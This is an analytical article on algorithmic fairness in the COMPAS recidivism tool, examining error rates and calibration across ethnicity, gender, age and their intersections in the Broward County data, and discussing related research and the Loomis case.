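The standard COMPAS dataset in AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) divides people into "Caucasian" and "Not Caucasian" by default. Black defendants make up 78 percent of the second group and Hispanic defendants 13 percent. Results for that group therefore mostly reflect Black defendants, and an unusual error rate among Hispanic defendants would barely change the group's overall rate.

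Even research about intersectional groups sometimes combines small ethnic groups into larger ones. *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* (2020) divides 6,167 people into four groups by gender and by whether they are white. The smallest group is the 480 white women. The 693 non-white women are mostly Black and include the 82 Hispanic women. The experiment can test whether a method handles two attributes at once, but not how well it works for small groups.

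Lee and colleagues showed that comparing only two groups can hide differences within them. They trained a model to give white and non-white defendants similar predictions. It did, but differences remained between ethnicities within the non-white group and between men and women.

Wider age bands put more people in each group. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* uses two bands, under 25 and 25 or over. The older band has 4,825 people, but only about a quarter of them are over 45, so its results mostly describe people between 25 and 45. Lee and colleagues split the data into three roughly equal bands: 27 and under, 28 to 37, and 38 and over. They used these bands only to compare groups, and their model used exact age. Their youngest band has about 2,050 people, compared with 1,347 people under 25, which would raise the estimated number of Hispanic women in the youngest band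 from 18 to about 27. But these bands give no separate results for people under 25 or over 45. Wider bands also don't help with the smallest ethnic groups, since the data include only two Native American women of any age.

Dropping small groups was the most common choice in the publications that Simson and colleagues examined. Keeping only Black and white defendants, as the OpenML version does, removes 14.5 percent of the file. Unlike with merging, a model is then trained without the people removed, but it could still be used on people like them.

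*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* tested how a model's accuracy for Hispanic women changed with the number of them in its training data. The paper's version of the file had 100 Hispanic women. The researchers set aside 20 for testing, then trained a simple model on the people in other groups plus 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the remaining Hispanic women. With none in the training data, the model was right about fewer than half of the 20, compared with 76 percent of people overall. Accuracy rose as the researchers added more Hispanic women, but the gains slowed at around 40. When they removed women from the smaller ethnic groups instead, accuracy was 39 percent for those women and 59 percent for men from the same ethnic groups.

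The test included only 20 people, so each one accounts for five percentage points and the exact figures mean little. The model also predicted a label based on prior offences, not two-year recidivism. Still, a fall from 76 percent to under 50 represents at least six people out of 20, which suggests that leaving a group out can both worsen predictions for its members and hide how bad those predictions are.

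Simson and colleagues suspect that researchers often merge or drop groups for convenience, because many fairness methods are easier to build and compare with two groups. They also mention privacy, which is a reasonable concern when a table cell contains only two people. But removing small groups does little to protect anyone here, because the published data already name the defendants. The better reason for leaving small groups out is that their results are unstable. Simson and colleagues accept that this problem has no easy solution, but want researchers to keep the groups and find ways to report the uncertainty.

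## Differences in scores and outcomes by ethnicity, by gender and by age

Most groups defined by a single attribute are large enough to have fairly stable error rates. For example, ProPublica's two-year file has 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, so chance would move their false positive rate by only about two percentage points either way. Nearly all the published comparisons use files that still contain the 998 surplus recidivists, so the reoffending rates they report are too high.

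### Black and white defendants

ProPublica tabulated risk labels against reoffending separately for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants as higher risk.

| Percent | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.85 | 23.45 |
| False negative rate | 27.99 | 47.72 |
| Positive predictive value | 63 | 59 |
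| Reoffended despite a low score | 35 | 29 |
| Violence score: false positive rate | 38.14 | 18.46 |
| Violence score: false negative rate | 38.37 | 62.62 |
| Violence score: positive predictive value | 21 | 17 |

Black defendants still had a higher false positive rate than white defendants when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as higher risk, leaving out medium scores. The rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, and the ratio between them grew from about two to about three.

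Northpointe, now called equivant, objected mainly about base rates, but in its statement it also accused the journalists of misdefining classification terms and misspecifying their regressions. Positive predictive value, the company's preferred measure, is similar for Black and white defendants. The small difference runs opposite to the disparity ProPublica reported, since a higher-risk label was correct slightly more often for Black defendants. ProPublica's own survival analysis gives the company some support, with a concordance of 62.3 percent for Black defendants and 62.5 percent for white defendants.

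In the same analysis, white defendants with high scores were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as white defendants with low scores, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. ProPublica concluded that the score performs differently for the two groups. The difference had a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence is suggestive but too weak to support that conclusion firmly.

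### Why the two sides could both be right

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) shows that the numbers cited by the two sides of the dispute are related by one equation, which can be derived in a few steps.

Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend. The tool labels a share 1 − FNR of these people higher risk, where FNR is the false negative rate. The number of correct higher-risk labels is therefore

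TP = (1 − FNR) × pN.

The positive predictive value, PPV, is TP / (TP + FP), where FP is the number of false positives. Rearranging gives

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

The false positive rate, FPR, is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend. Substituting the two lines above, N cancels and leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here is the equation with the Broward figures in it:

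| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| Product, the false positive rate | 0.448 | 0.235 |

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any tool, even one that assigns scores at random. It implies that if two groups have different base rates, and a tool has the same predictive value and false negative rate for both, their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are trivial or unattainable, such as a tool that produces no false positives.

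It also gives a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from base rates. If COMPAS had the same predictive value (61 percent) and false negative rate (37 percent) for both groups, the false positive rates would still be about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. This 16-point gap compares with an actual gap of 21 points.

However, the equation only requires the groups to differ in predictive value or in at least one error rate. It does not require both error rates to differ as they did in Broward. A tool with a predictive value of 61 percent for both groups could also have a false positive rate of 32 percent for both, but it would then miss 52 percent of Black reoffenders and 21 percent of white ones. The arithmetic allows this, though COMPAS scores probably aren't informative enough to identify that many white reoffenders at that false positive rate.

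Chouldechova's argument starts from test fairness, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whichever group they belong to. Chouldechova states that equal predictive values follow from this, but they follow only if the scores above the cut-off are distributed the same way in both groups. If one group has a larger share of 9s and 10s among its higher-risk members, its predictive value will be higher even when test fairness holds. This may partly explain the difference between 63 and 59 percent.

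The recorded base rates, p, may also be wrong, since unequal policing can distort them. Mayson argues that some kinds of risk may be impossible to measure without racial distortion, and that such risks cannot justify state coercion. Barenstein's correction does not solve this problem, because it slightly raises the ratio of the two values of p/(1 − p), from 1.63 to 1.73.

### What unequal error rates cost

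Chouldechova also worked out what the gap would mean under a simple policy that gives everyone labelled higher risk a heavier penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty differs between the groups by the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label meant 30 more days in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend an average of 30 × (0.4485 − 0.2345) ≈ 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants who did not reoffend. Black defendants who did reoffend would spend about 5.9 more days in jail on average than white defendants who did, because COMPAS labelled a smaller share of them lower risk.

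The gap in false positive rates remains even among defendants with minor charges and few prior offences, so it does not come only from those with long records and serious charges. Chouldechova found this by looking only at people charged with misdemeanors and dividing them by number of priors. False positive rates rose with the number of priors in both groups. Equalising the overall rates would not guarantee equal rates at each level of criminal record.

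Chouldechova thinks balancing error rates is desirable for some uses, even though the scores will then usually mean different things for different groups. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* reaches a similar conclusion by comparison with discrimination in hiring, but is more tentative about how to resolve the conflict than about the comparison. The choice depends on whether an innocent person's chance of a wrong label matters more than a label meaning the same thing for everybody, which no calculation on the Broward dataset can settle.

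### ProPublica's regression

The groups in the error-rate comparison also differ in age and criminal record. To allow for this, ProPublica used a logistic regression to estimate the probability of a higher-risk label from ethnicity, gender, age band, number of priors, current charge (misdemeanor or felony) and whether the person went on to reoffend. ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get the label, other factors being equal.

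The 45 percent comes from a coefficient of 0.477, which is on the log-odds scale and needs converting. The model's constant, −1.526, describes a white man between 25 and 45 with no priors and a felony charge who did not reoffend. His probability of the label is

1 / (1 + e^1.526) = 0.179.

For a Black man who is otherwise the same, the log-odds are −1.526 + 0.477 = −1.049, and the probability is

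1 / (1 + e^1.049) = 0.259.

Dividing 0.259 by 0.179 gives 1.45, or 45 percent more. In absolute terms the difference is eight percentage points.

The 45 percent applies only to this reference person. The coefficient multiplies everyone's odds by 1.61, but the effect on the probability depends on the person's starting probability. With five priors, for example, the two men's probabilities would be 45 and 57 percent, and the Black man would be 26 percent more likely to get the label. ProPublica's 77 percent figure for the violence score comes from the same kind of calculation and has the same limitation.

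### Hispanic defendants

Hispanic defendants received less attention, partly because ProPublica published no error table for them. In ProPublica's regression, they were less likely than comparable white defendants to be labelled higher risk. The reference man's probability of receiving that label falls from 18 to 12 percent if he is Hispanic.

*The Biased Algorithm* (Hamilton, 2019) compared Hispanic defendants with everyone else in ProPublica's two regression files, which cover 6,172 people for the general score and 4,020 for the violence score. Hispanic defendants had fewer priors, lower average scores and a reoffending rate about a fifth lower. The two groups did not differ significantly in age or gender, so neither seems to explain these differences.

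COMPAS ranked Hispanic defendants less accurately than other defendants on both scores. Hispanic defendants who reoffended scored on average only about one point higher than those who did not, compared with at least two points higher among everyone else. Of the Hispanic defendants with high scores, 57 percent reoffended, compared with 75 percent of other defendants with high scores. Only 14 percent of Hispanic reoffenders had high scores.

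Hamilton then tested for two kinds of bias with a series of regressions. If COMPAS overstated the risk of Hispanic defendants at every score, they would reoffend less often than others with the same score. If the score was less informative for them, their reoffending rate would rise less steeply with the score.

| Test | General score | Violence score |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic defendants reoffend less at the same score | No clear evidence (p = 0.380) | Yes (p = 0.04) |
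| Reoffending rises less steeply with the score | Yes (p = 0.015) | No clear evidence (p = 0.143) |

Hamilton concluded that COMPAS overpredicts risk for Hispanic defendants. These tests weakly support that conclusion for the violence score. For the general score, they instead support the conclusion that a high score is less informative about a Hispanic defendant than about others. That can hurt someone with a high score, but it also means that COMPAS misses more Hispanic reoffenders, which benefits them.

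Some of these results are based on small numbers of people. Hamilton's percentages imply that about 46 of the 509 Hispanic defendants had high scores, so the 57 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, which still leaves it below 75 percent. The violence results by individual score are much less reliable. The reoffending rate among Hispanic defendants drops to zero at a score of 7, rises at 8 and 9, and is zero again at 10, which looks more like the result of having too few people than a property of the tool.

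The results for Hispanic defendants also depend on the comparison group. More than half of the non-Hispanic defendants are Black, and Black defendants reoffended at higher rates in every risk category. ProPublica instead compared Hispanic defendants with white defendants in a survival model, and found no clear difference in how the score related to reoffending. Hamilton suggests that cultural factors missing from COMPAS probably explain the results, but the Broward dataset has no information to test this.

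### Men and women

The gap between men and women is almost a mirror image of the one between Black and white defendants. Downey, in *Fairness by Gender*, a set of worked calculations for students, built the four-cell tables from the file of 7,214:

| Percent | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47.3 | 35.7 |
| False positive rate | 32.4 | 32.1 |
| False negative rate | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| Positive predictive value | 63.5 | 51.3 |
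| Reoffended despite a low score | 33.0 | 24.3 |

The error rates for men and women are nearly equal, so COMPAS passes ProPublica's test, but it fails Northpointe's because the higher-risk label was right for 64 percent of the men who received it and only 51 percent of the women. By Chouldechova's equation, this difference is unavoidable when error rates are nearly equal and base rates differ. ProPublica had noticed the same problem among defendants with high scores. Within two years, 61.2 percent of the men in that group reoffended, but only 47.5 percent of the women.

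Downey also compared reoffending at each score from 1 to 10. Women reoffended less than men at every score. Their scores were one to two points higher than those of men who reoffended at the same rate, so women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5 or 6.

A tool could overestimate women's risk without anyone treating women more harshly. Suppose 800 men and 200 women give identical answers to the questionnaire, and 50 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women reoffend. A tool that ignores gender would predict the combined rate, 47 percent, for everyone. That is three percentage points too low for the men and 12 too high for the women. The error is larger for women because fewer women contribute to the combined rate.

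In *The sexist algorithm* (2019), Hamilton, like Downey, concluded that COMPAS distinguished reoffenders from others reasonably well for both genders but put too many women in the higher risk categories. The violence score overstated women's risk even more. According to *Justice served?* (2019), a Research Outreach feature on this work, 25 percent of women rated high risk reoffended violently, compared with 52 percent of men. The feature reports Hamilton's explanation that the developers trained the tool mostly on men and left out factors that matter more for women, such as trauma, past sexual victimisation, unstable relationships and the stress of parenting.

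If COMPAS scores are merely too high for women, a county can lower them or use a different cut-off, but if its questions are wrong for women, COMPAS needs new ones. Downey's results point mostly to the first problem, because COMPAS ranks women almost as accurately as men, with a concordance of about 69 percent for women and 71 percent for men. New questions might still improve the accuracy for women.

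To give both genders the same predictive value as in the file as a whole, Downey would set separate cut-offs, near 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. The drawback is that error rates would differ widely. The false positive rate would be 39 percent for men and 9 percent for women, and COMPAS would miss 31 percent of male reoffenders and 74 percent of female ones.

ProPublica also reported that women were 19.4 percent more likely than men to be labelled higher risk, other factors being equal. This is weaker evidence than the reoffending rates, because the estimate shrank by nearly half when Rudin and colleagues rebuilt the file. It also doesn't show whether the score overstates women's risk, since a score that did not use gender could give men and women with the same answers the same label and still overstate the risk for women. Without any adjustment, women got the higher-risk label slightly less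 often than men, 42 percent against 47 percent. In the regression for the violence score, women were about half as likely as comparable men to get the label, but a high score still indicated a much lower risk for a woman than for a man.

The problem also occurs outside COMPAS. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises a 2016 study of the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a tool for people under federal supervision. The tool strongly predicted arrests for both genders but overestimated how often women would reoffend.

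### The women's test and the Loomis case

Northpointe sells a version of COMPAS designed for women, but Broward County did not use it. Research Outreach notes that a 2010 validation study had already found that men in the county reoffended at far higher rates than women.

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected to any use of gender in his COMPAS score. The state had charged him with five counts over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. He scored high on all three risk scales in his COMPAS report. The judge refused probation, citing the report, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

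Loomis appealed partly on the ground that the use of gender violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that any tool that does not distinguish men from women "will misclassify both genders", so using gender makes the results more accurate and benefits both defendants and the courts. It added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. The judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

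The Broward results support the general point about misclassification, but they do not show that COMPAS used gender in a way that corrected the misclassification. Neither side in the Loomis case could establish how COMPAS used gender, because the method was a trade secret. Loomis argued that the tool counted being male as a risk factor. The state said that everyone takes the same assessment and the software then compares each person with a reference group of their own gender.

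This difference matters more than the ruling suggests. If being male raises the score, the tool can correct for men's higher reoffending rate. Comparing women only with other women hides that difference, because the riskiest tenth of women would all receive a 10, just like the riskiest tenth of men, even if the women reoffended far less often. If the state's account is right, COMPAS would tend to produce the pattern that Downey found in Broward County, where a woman has a lower risk than a man with the same score. It is unclear whether Broward County's scores used separate reference groups.

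The court required written warnings with every COMPAS report given to judges at sentencing. Among other things, the warnings cover the secrecy of the method, the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin and the concern that the tool rates minority offenders too high. They don't cover the risk of overrating women. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the warnings are unlikely to work because they don't show judges how strong the criticisms are or how much to discount a score.

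Two years later, Canada's Supreme Court was stricter about validation. In *Ewert v. Canada*, as Hamilton describes it, the court found it unjust to use a different risk tool on Indigenous prisoners without evidence that the tool was free of cultural bias. Under that standard, a lack of data on a small group would count against using the tool on its members.

Loomis made no claim under the equal protection clause, the part of the US Constitution normally used to challenge distinctions by sex, so the court did not decide that issue. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Hellman's *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* explains that constitutional law usually forbids using sex as a stand-in for other traits but allows it where it tracks "real differences" between men and women, and that it is surprisingly unclear which cases belong in which category.

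### Age

Age had the strongest effect of any personal characteristic in ProPublica's regression. People under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to be labelled higher risk as people between 25 and 45 with the same record, charge, ethnicity, gender and later outcome. For the violence score, ProPublica reported that they were "6.4 times more likely", which means 7.4 times as likely.

The coefficients can be turned into probabilities in the same way as before. The reference man did not reoffend, so for him a higher-risk label is a false positive, and these are the model's estimates of the false positive rate for white men with no priors and a felony charge:

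| Percent labelled higher risk | General score | Violence score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 45 | 71 |
| 25 to 45 | 18 | 10 |
| Over 45 | 5 | 2 |

By these estimates, most young men with no record would get a medium or high score for violence. Age is a direct input to the score, which helps explain this. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections tells its staff that someone who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision, will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The true effect of age may be larger than the table suggests, because ProPublica's file puts some people in the next age band up even though they were under 25 when they were scored.

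Rudin and colleagues tried to work out how age enters the score. Northpointe's documentation describes a linear formula, in which each extra year of age lowers the raw score by the same amount. To check this, the researchers looked for people of each age who had no criminal history before their current arrest. These people should have the lowest possible raw score for their age, because everything else in the formula can only add to it. If the formula were linear in age, these lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age.

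They formed a curve instead. This is how much each extra year of age appeared to take off the raw score:

| General score | Points per year | Violence score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 33 | 0.056 | Up to 21 | 0.205 |
| 33 to 50 | 0.032 | 21 to 34 | 0.070 |
| Over 50 | 0.021 | 34 to 48 | 0.040 |
| | | Over 48 | 0.025 |

One year of age changes the violence score about eight times as much at 20 as at 55. The curves rest on only about 100 people each, and the researchers did not have people's answers to the questions on work or drug use. They had to assume that at most ages at least one person had the lowest-risk answers to those questions as well. This seems plausible, and the smoothness of the curves supports it, but only Northpointe could confirm it.

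Rudin and colleagues used their age curve to dispute ProPublica's estimate for ethnicity. About one in four Black defendants in the file was under 25, compared with one in six white defendants, so if a regression gets the effect of age wrong, some of that effect can show up as an effect of ethnicity. Rudin and colleagues subtracted the curve from the raw scores and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without ethnicity. Adding ethnicity hardly improved the predictions, so they concluded that COMPAS depends on it weakly at most after accounting for age and criminal history.

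ProPublica's published regression uses three age bands, not the linear effect of age that Rudin and colleagues say it assumed. But the bands treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same, although their raw scores would differ by about 0.7 points on the researchers' curve. If Black defendants are also younger within the bands, the 45 percent figure is probably too high.

It is hard to tell how much too high the scores are. Adding ethnicity reduced the typical prediction error by between 1.5 and 2.7 percent, depending on the kind of model. This is a small improvement, but a real difference between groups can do little for predictions about individuals. If the whole improvement came from a gap between Black defendants and everyone else, the gap would be roughly 0.2 points on the raw scale, about the same as the effect of being three or four years younger. Such a gap could also come from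 the missing answers on work and drug use, so it would not mean that COMPAS uses ethnicity itself.

Rudin and colleagues have a separate objection to the comparison of error rates. They found that a model based only on age would be as "unfair" to Black defendants as COMPAS, by ProPublica's measure. ProPublica adjusted for age and criminal record in its regression, which suggests that it considered them legitimate reasons for a higher score, but it did not adjust for them when it compared error rates.

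A comparison by ethnicity alone is partly a comparison by age, which weakens the error rates as evidence that COMPAS singles out Black defendants. The errors still affected the 805 Black defendants who got a higher-risk label and did not reoffend. Separating age from ethnicity requires looking at young and old defendants within each ethnic group.

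## Differences between groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity together

In ProPublica's two-year file, COMPAS has a false positive rate of 32 percent for both men and women. But each figure is an average over defendants of every age and ethnicity, and the two averages can be equal even if the rates for the groups within them differ widely.

There are three kinds of figures for combined groups such as young Black men: their recorded reoffending rates, their COMPAS scores, and the predictions for them from models that researchers later trained on the Broward dataset. These are easy to confuse because all three are high for young Black men, but only the COMPAS scores are direct evidence about COMPAS.

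### Fairness gerrymandering

Suppose a county has 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women. A rule labels every Black man and every white woman higher risk, and nobody else.

| Percent labelled higher risk | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| White | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Both ethnicities | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The rule satisfies demographic parity for gender and for ethnicity, even though its decisions depend only on gender and ethnicity. Kearns and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering in 2018. Lee and colleagues explain that predictions can be independent of each attribute separately and still depend on a combination of them. But if every combined group has the same rate, every broader group also has that rate, because a broader group's rate is a weighted average of the rates of its parts.

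The groups in the Broward dataset are very unequal in size, so this rule would be obvious there. It would label 83 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants higher risk. A subtler rule could still escape notice. For example, a tool could label 46 percent of each of four groups (Black defendants, white defendants, men and women) higher risk while labelling 76 percent of white women, 20 percent of Black women, about 52 percent of Black men and about 37 percent of white men.

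In this example, each of the four groups has about 145 more or fewer labels than it would if the rate were 46 percent in every group. That is a difference of less than six percentage points for the 2,626 Black men but 30 points for the 482 white women, so large disparities are easiest to hide in small groups.

Kearns and colleagues proposed measuring unfairness by multiplying a group's gap by its share of the population. Ferrara and colleagues quote the objection that this may not protect small groups, even when they are treated very unfairly. Hispanic women are 1.3 percent of the 6,172 defendants in the file, so a gap of 100 percentage points for them would count about as much as a gap of 2.6 points for Black defendants.

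### Recorded reoffending

Lee and colleagues compared two-year recidivism across the 24 groups formed by combining four ethnicity categories, two genders and three age bands. Black men aged 27 or under had the highest recorded rate.

The paper shows these rates in a chart. Counts in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* make it possible to work out rates for some broader combinations:

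| | People | Percent recorded as reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 2,626 | 56 |
| Other men | 2,371 | 40 |
| Black women | 549 | 37 |
| Other women | 626 | 34 |
| Men under 25 | 1,101 | 60 |
| Men 25 or over | 3,896 | 45 |
| Women under 25 | 246 | 38 |
| Women 25 or over | 929 | 34 |

The gap in reoffending rates between Black defendants and everyone else is 16 percentage points among men. Among women it is only three points, which is small enough to be due to chance. Similarly, men under 25 reoffended much more often than older men, but young women reoffended only slightly more often than older women. A comparison by ethnicity alone gives a gap of about 14 points, which is close to the gap among men, who make up four fifths of the defendants, but much larger than the gap among women.

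The age difference between Black and white defendants does not explain the whole ethnic gap in reoffending. About 61 percent of Black defendants under 25 reoffended, compared with 49 percent of white defendants under 25. About 49 percent of Black defendants aged 25 or over also reoffended.

All these rates include the 998 surplus recidivists, and part of the gap among men may reflect policing.

### COMPAS's own errors

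The same 2023 paper reports false positive rates for COMPAS's scores, with the usual cut-off of 5. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44 percent of Black men and 19 percent of other men higher risk. The paper's other counts give approximate rates for two groups of women:

| | People who did not reoffend | False positive rate, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 1,168 | 44 |
| Black women | 346 | about 35 |
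| White women | 312 | 29 |
| Men who are not Black | 1,433 | 19 |

The false positive rate for Black women could be anywhere from 31 to 39 percent, because the published figures are rounded. Even so, Black men had a higher rate than Black women, while white women had a higher rate than men who are not Black. These gaps run in opposite directions, so the overall rates for men and women are nearly equal. The made-up rule puts the same two groups at a disadvantage, but to a much greater degree. Differences in criminal record, which these rates do not take into account, may explain some of the gaps.

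Lee and colleagues credit ProPublica with finding that Black men were the most likely to be wrongly labelled high risk. That finding is not in ProPublica's method article. Its error tables cover all defendants, Black defendants and white defendants, but don't divide them by gender. The findings highlighted in ProPublica's main story also compare Black and white defendants. The claim is true of the four groups in the table, but the evidence for it comes from the 2023 paper.

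COMPAS labelled 167 of the 246 women under 25 higher risk, or 68 percent, though only 38 percent of the 246 reoffended. The false positive rate for women under 25 was about 61 percent, compared with about 51 percent for men under 25 and 44 percent for Black men of all ages. Long criminal records do not explain the rate for young women. Of the 101 women under 25 who had no priors and did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled 61 higher risk.

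COMPAS wrongly labelled as higher risk most of the young women who did not reoffend, which the equal error rates for men and women overall do not show. The false positive rate for Black men under 25 may be as high or higher, but the published counts do not give it.

### Effects that add up and effects that interact

Among men, recorded reoffending was about 15 percentage points higher for those under 25; among women, it was about four points higher. Age and gender therefore interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Northpointe's documented formula subtracts points for age without regard to gender. Such a score would add as much for youth to a woman's estimated risk as to a man's, and would overrate young women's risk. The Broward figures fit this explanation, but it is hard to confirm because the weights are secret and the scores may use separate reference groups for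 women.

ProPublica's regression has a similar limitation. It has one coefficient for each ethnicity, age band and gender but none for combinations of them, so it assumes that their effects add up on the log-odds scale. ProPublica's survival model did include interaction terms, but they were between ethnicity and risk level.

Take a Black man under 25 with a felony charge and no priors who did not reoffend. His log-odds of being labelled higher risk are the constant plus the coefficients for being under 25 and for being Black:

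−1.526 + 1.308 + 0.477 = 0.259,

which is a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.259) = 0.56. For a white man over 45 who is otherwise the same, the sum is

−1.526 − 1.356 = −2.882,

and the probability is 0.05. The same calculation gives the other combinations:

| Percent labelled higher risk | White man | Black man |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 44.6 | 56.4 |
| 25 to 45 | 17.9 | 25.9 |
| Over 45 | 5.3 | 8.3 |

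The gap in predicted probability between Black and white men is about 12 percentage points in the youngest age band and three in the oldest. ProPublica's model has no interaction terms, so being Black multiplies the odds by 1.61 in every row, which changes probabilities near 50 percent the most. The shrinking gap therefore results from ProPublica's choice of model and is not a finding about older defendants.

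An interaction term would be an extra number added only for defendants who are both Black and under 25. If it were 0.5 and the other coefficients stayed the same, the young Black man's probability would be 68 percent. If it were −0.5, his probability would be 44 percent, about the same as for a young white man. In practice, the other coefficients would also change. For example, the one for being Black would describe only defendants aged 25 or over. The file has several hundred Black men under 25, enough to estimate the term with useful precision.

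For the smallest groups, the results depend almost entirely on the assumption. The regression estimates that a Native American woman under 25 with a felony charge, no priors and no new offence has an 80 percent chance of being labelled higher risk, but there is no such woman in the file. The model adds a coefficient based on 11 Native Americans to the general effects of being young and female, and the data cannot show whether the sum is right.

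### Searching for the groups with the largest errors

Researchers who choose groups in advance can miss the ones with the largest errors, so some use a program to search for them. There are 11,907 possible groups if each is defined by gender, six ethnicities, two age bands, two levels of charge and three bands of priors, and can include one or more values of each attribute.

Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, developed a method called bias scan for this. They first converted each COMPAS score into a probability of reoffending, using the recorded outcomes of people with that score. They then looked for a group whose members reoffended more or less often than these probabilities implied. For a group S, the scan calculates

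score(S) = max over q of [ log q × Σ yᵢ − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ) ],

where pᵢ is a member's predicted probability and yᵢ is 1 if the person reoffended and 0 otherwise. The number q is the factor by which the group's predicted odds are wrong. If q is 1, the predictions fit and the score is zero. The score rises when the error is larger or the group has more members.

The program starts with a group and improves it one attribute at a time, choosing the best set of ethnicities, then the best set of age bands, and so on until the score stops rising. A mathematical shortcut finds the best set of values for one attribute without trying every set. To allow for chance, the researchers also ran the search on outcomes simulated as if the predictions were correct.

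The scan first found errors linked to the number of priors. After adding priors to the prediction model, it found two more groups:

| Group | People | Predicted to reoffend, percent | Recorded as reoffending, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 priors | 1,215 | 60 | 72 |
| No priors | 2,085 | 38 | 29 |
| Men under 25 | 1,101 | 50 | 60 |
| Women with a misdemeanor charge and a score of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 | 202 | 38 | 21 |

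The predictions were about 110 reoffenders too low for young men and about 34 too high for the group of women. The evidence is stronger for young men (p < 0.005) than for the women (p = 0.035). There is no obvious reason why COMPAS would overestimate the risk of women who score 3 or 6 but not those who score 4 or 5, so this pattern of scores probably arose by chance in the search. A general tendency to overestimate the risk of women with minor charges is more believable, and it agrees with other evidence that COMPAS overestimates women's risk.

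Zhang and Neill found no significant bias by ethnicity. This does not conflict with the large gap in false positive rates, because the scan's test is closer to Northpointe's standard than to ProPublica's. The two standards can give very different results, as they do for young men. COMPAS scores understated how often young men reoffended, yet COMPAS also labelled as higher risk about half of those who did not reoffend.

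*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* extends this method to either standard. Its Conditional Bias Scan compares a group with its counterpart, such as Black women with other women. It estimates how COMPAS would have treated the group's members if it had treated them like similar people outside the group, then searches for the largest difference between that estimate and their actual treatment. Among Black defendants, this difference was largest for men, whose false positive rate was 44 percent. When the scan instead compared reoffending among people with the same score or label, it found no significant bias against Black defendants.

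The paper found a disparity for older men. COMPAS labelled 772 men aged 25 or over with at most five priors as higher risk, and 52 percent of them reoffended. Among 641 younger men with the same label and similar records, 67 percent did. This supports the earlier finding about young men, since both imply that a given score means more risk for a young man than for an older one. Other results in the paper have little support. For example, when the program searched for men whom COMPAS overrated, it picked out seven Native American men aged 25 or over by comparing them with two Native American women, both of whom had reoffended.

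### Listing every group above a minimum size

Another approach is to list every group that has enough members and sort the list. *Looking for Trouble*, by Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, introduced DivExplorer, a tool that does this. For each combination of attribute values, it calculates an error rate and subtracts the rate for the whole file. The difference is called divergence. The paper sets a minimum group size because error rates in very small groups are erratic and affect few people.

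Their error rates are not comparable with ProPublica's. The overall false positive rate is 9 percent and the false negative rate 70 percent, so they seem to have counted only high scores, 8 to 10, as predictions of reoffending. The first three groups below come from a search limited to groups of at least about 600 people. The last two come from a follow-up by the same team, *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021), which lowered the minimum to about 100.

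| Group | People, approximately | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black men aged 25 to 45 with more than 3 priors | 800 | False positive rate 31 percent |
| White defendants over 45 | 620 | False negative rate 93 percent |
| Black men under 25 | 680 | Overall error rate 9 points above average |
| Men under 25 with more than 3 priors | 120 | False positive rate 68 percent |
| White defendants over 45 with a misdemeanor charge | 310 | False negative rate 100 percent |

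The most striking figure, the false positive rate of 68 percent, is based on very few people. Most young men with that many priors reoffended, and the paper's test statistic implies that only about 22 did not. COMPAS would have given about 15 of those 22 a high score. The 31 percent rate for Black men aged 25 to 45 with more than three priors is based on roughly 220 people, so it is much more reliable.

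A minimum group size of about 600 also excludes Hispanic defendants as a group, since there are only 509. A minimum of about 100 still excludes the 82 Hispanic women. Lowering it further would include them, but it would also add many gaps that are due to chance.

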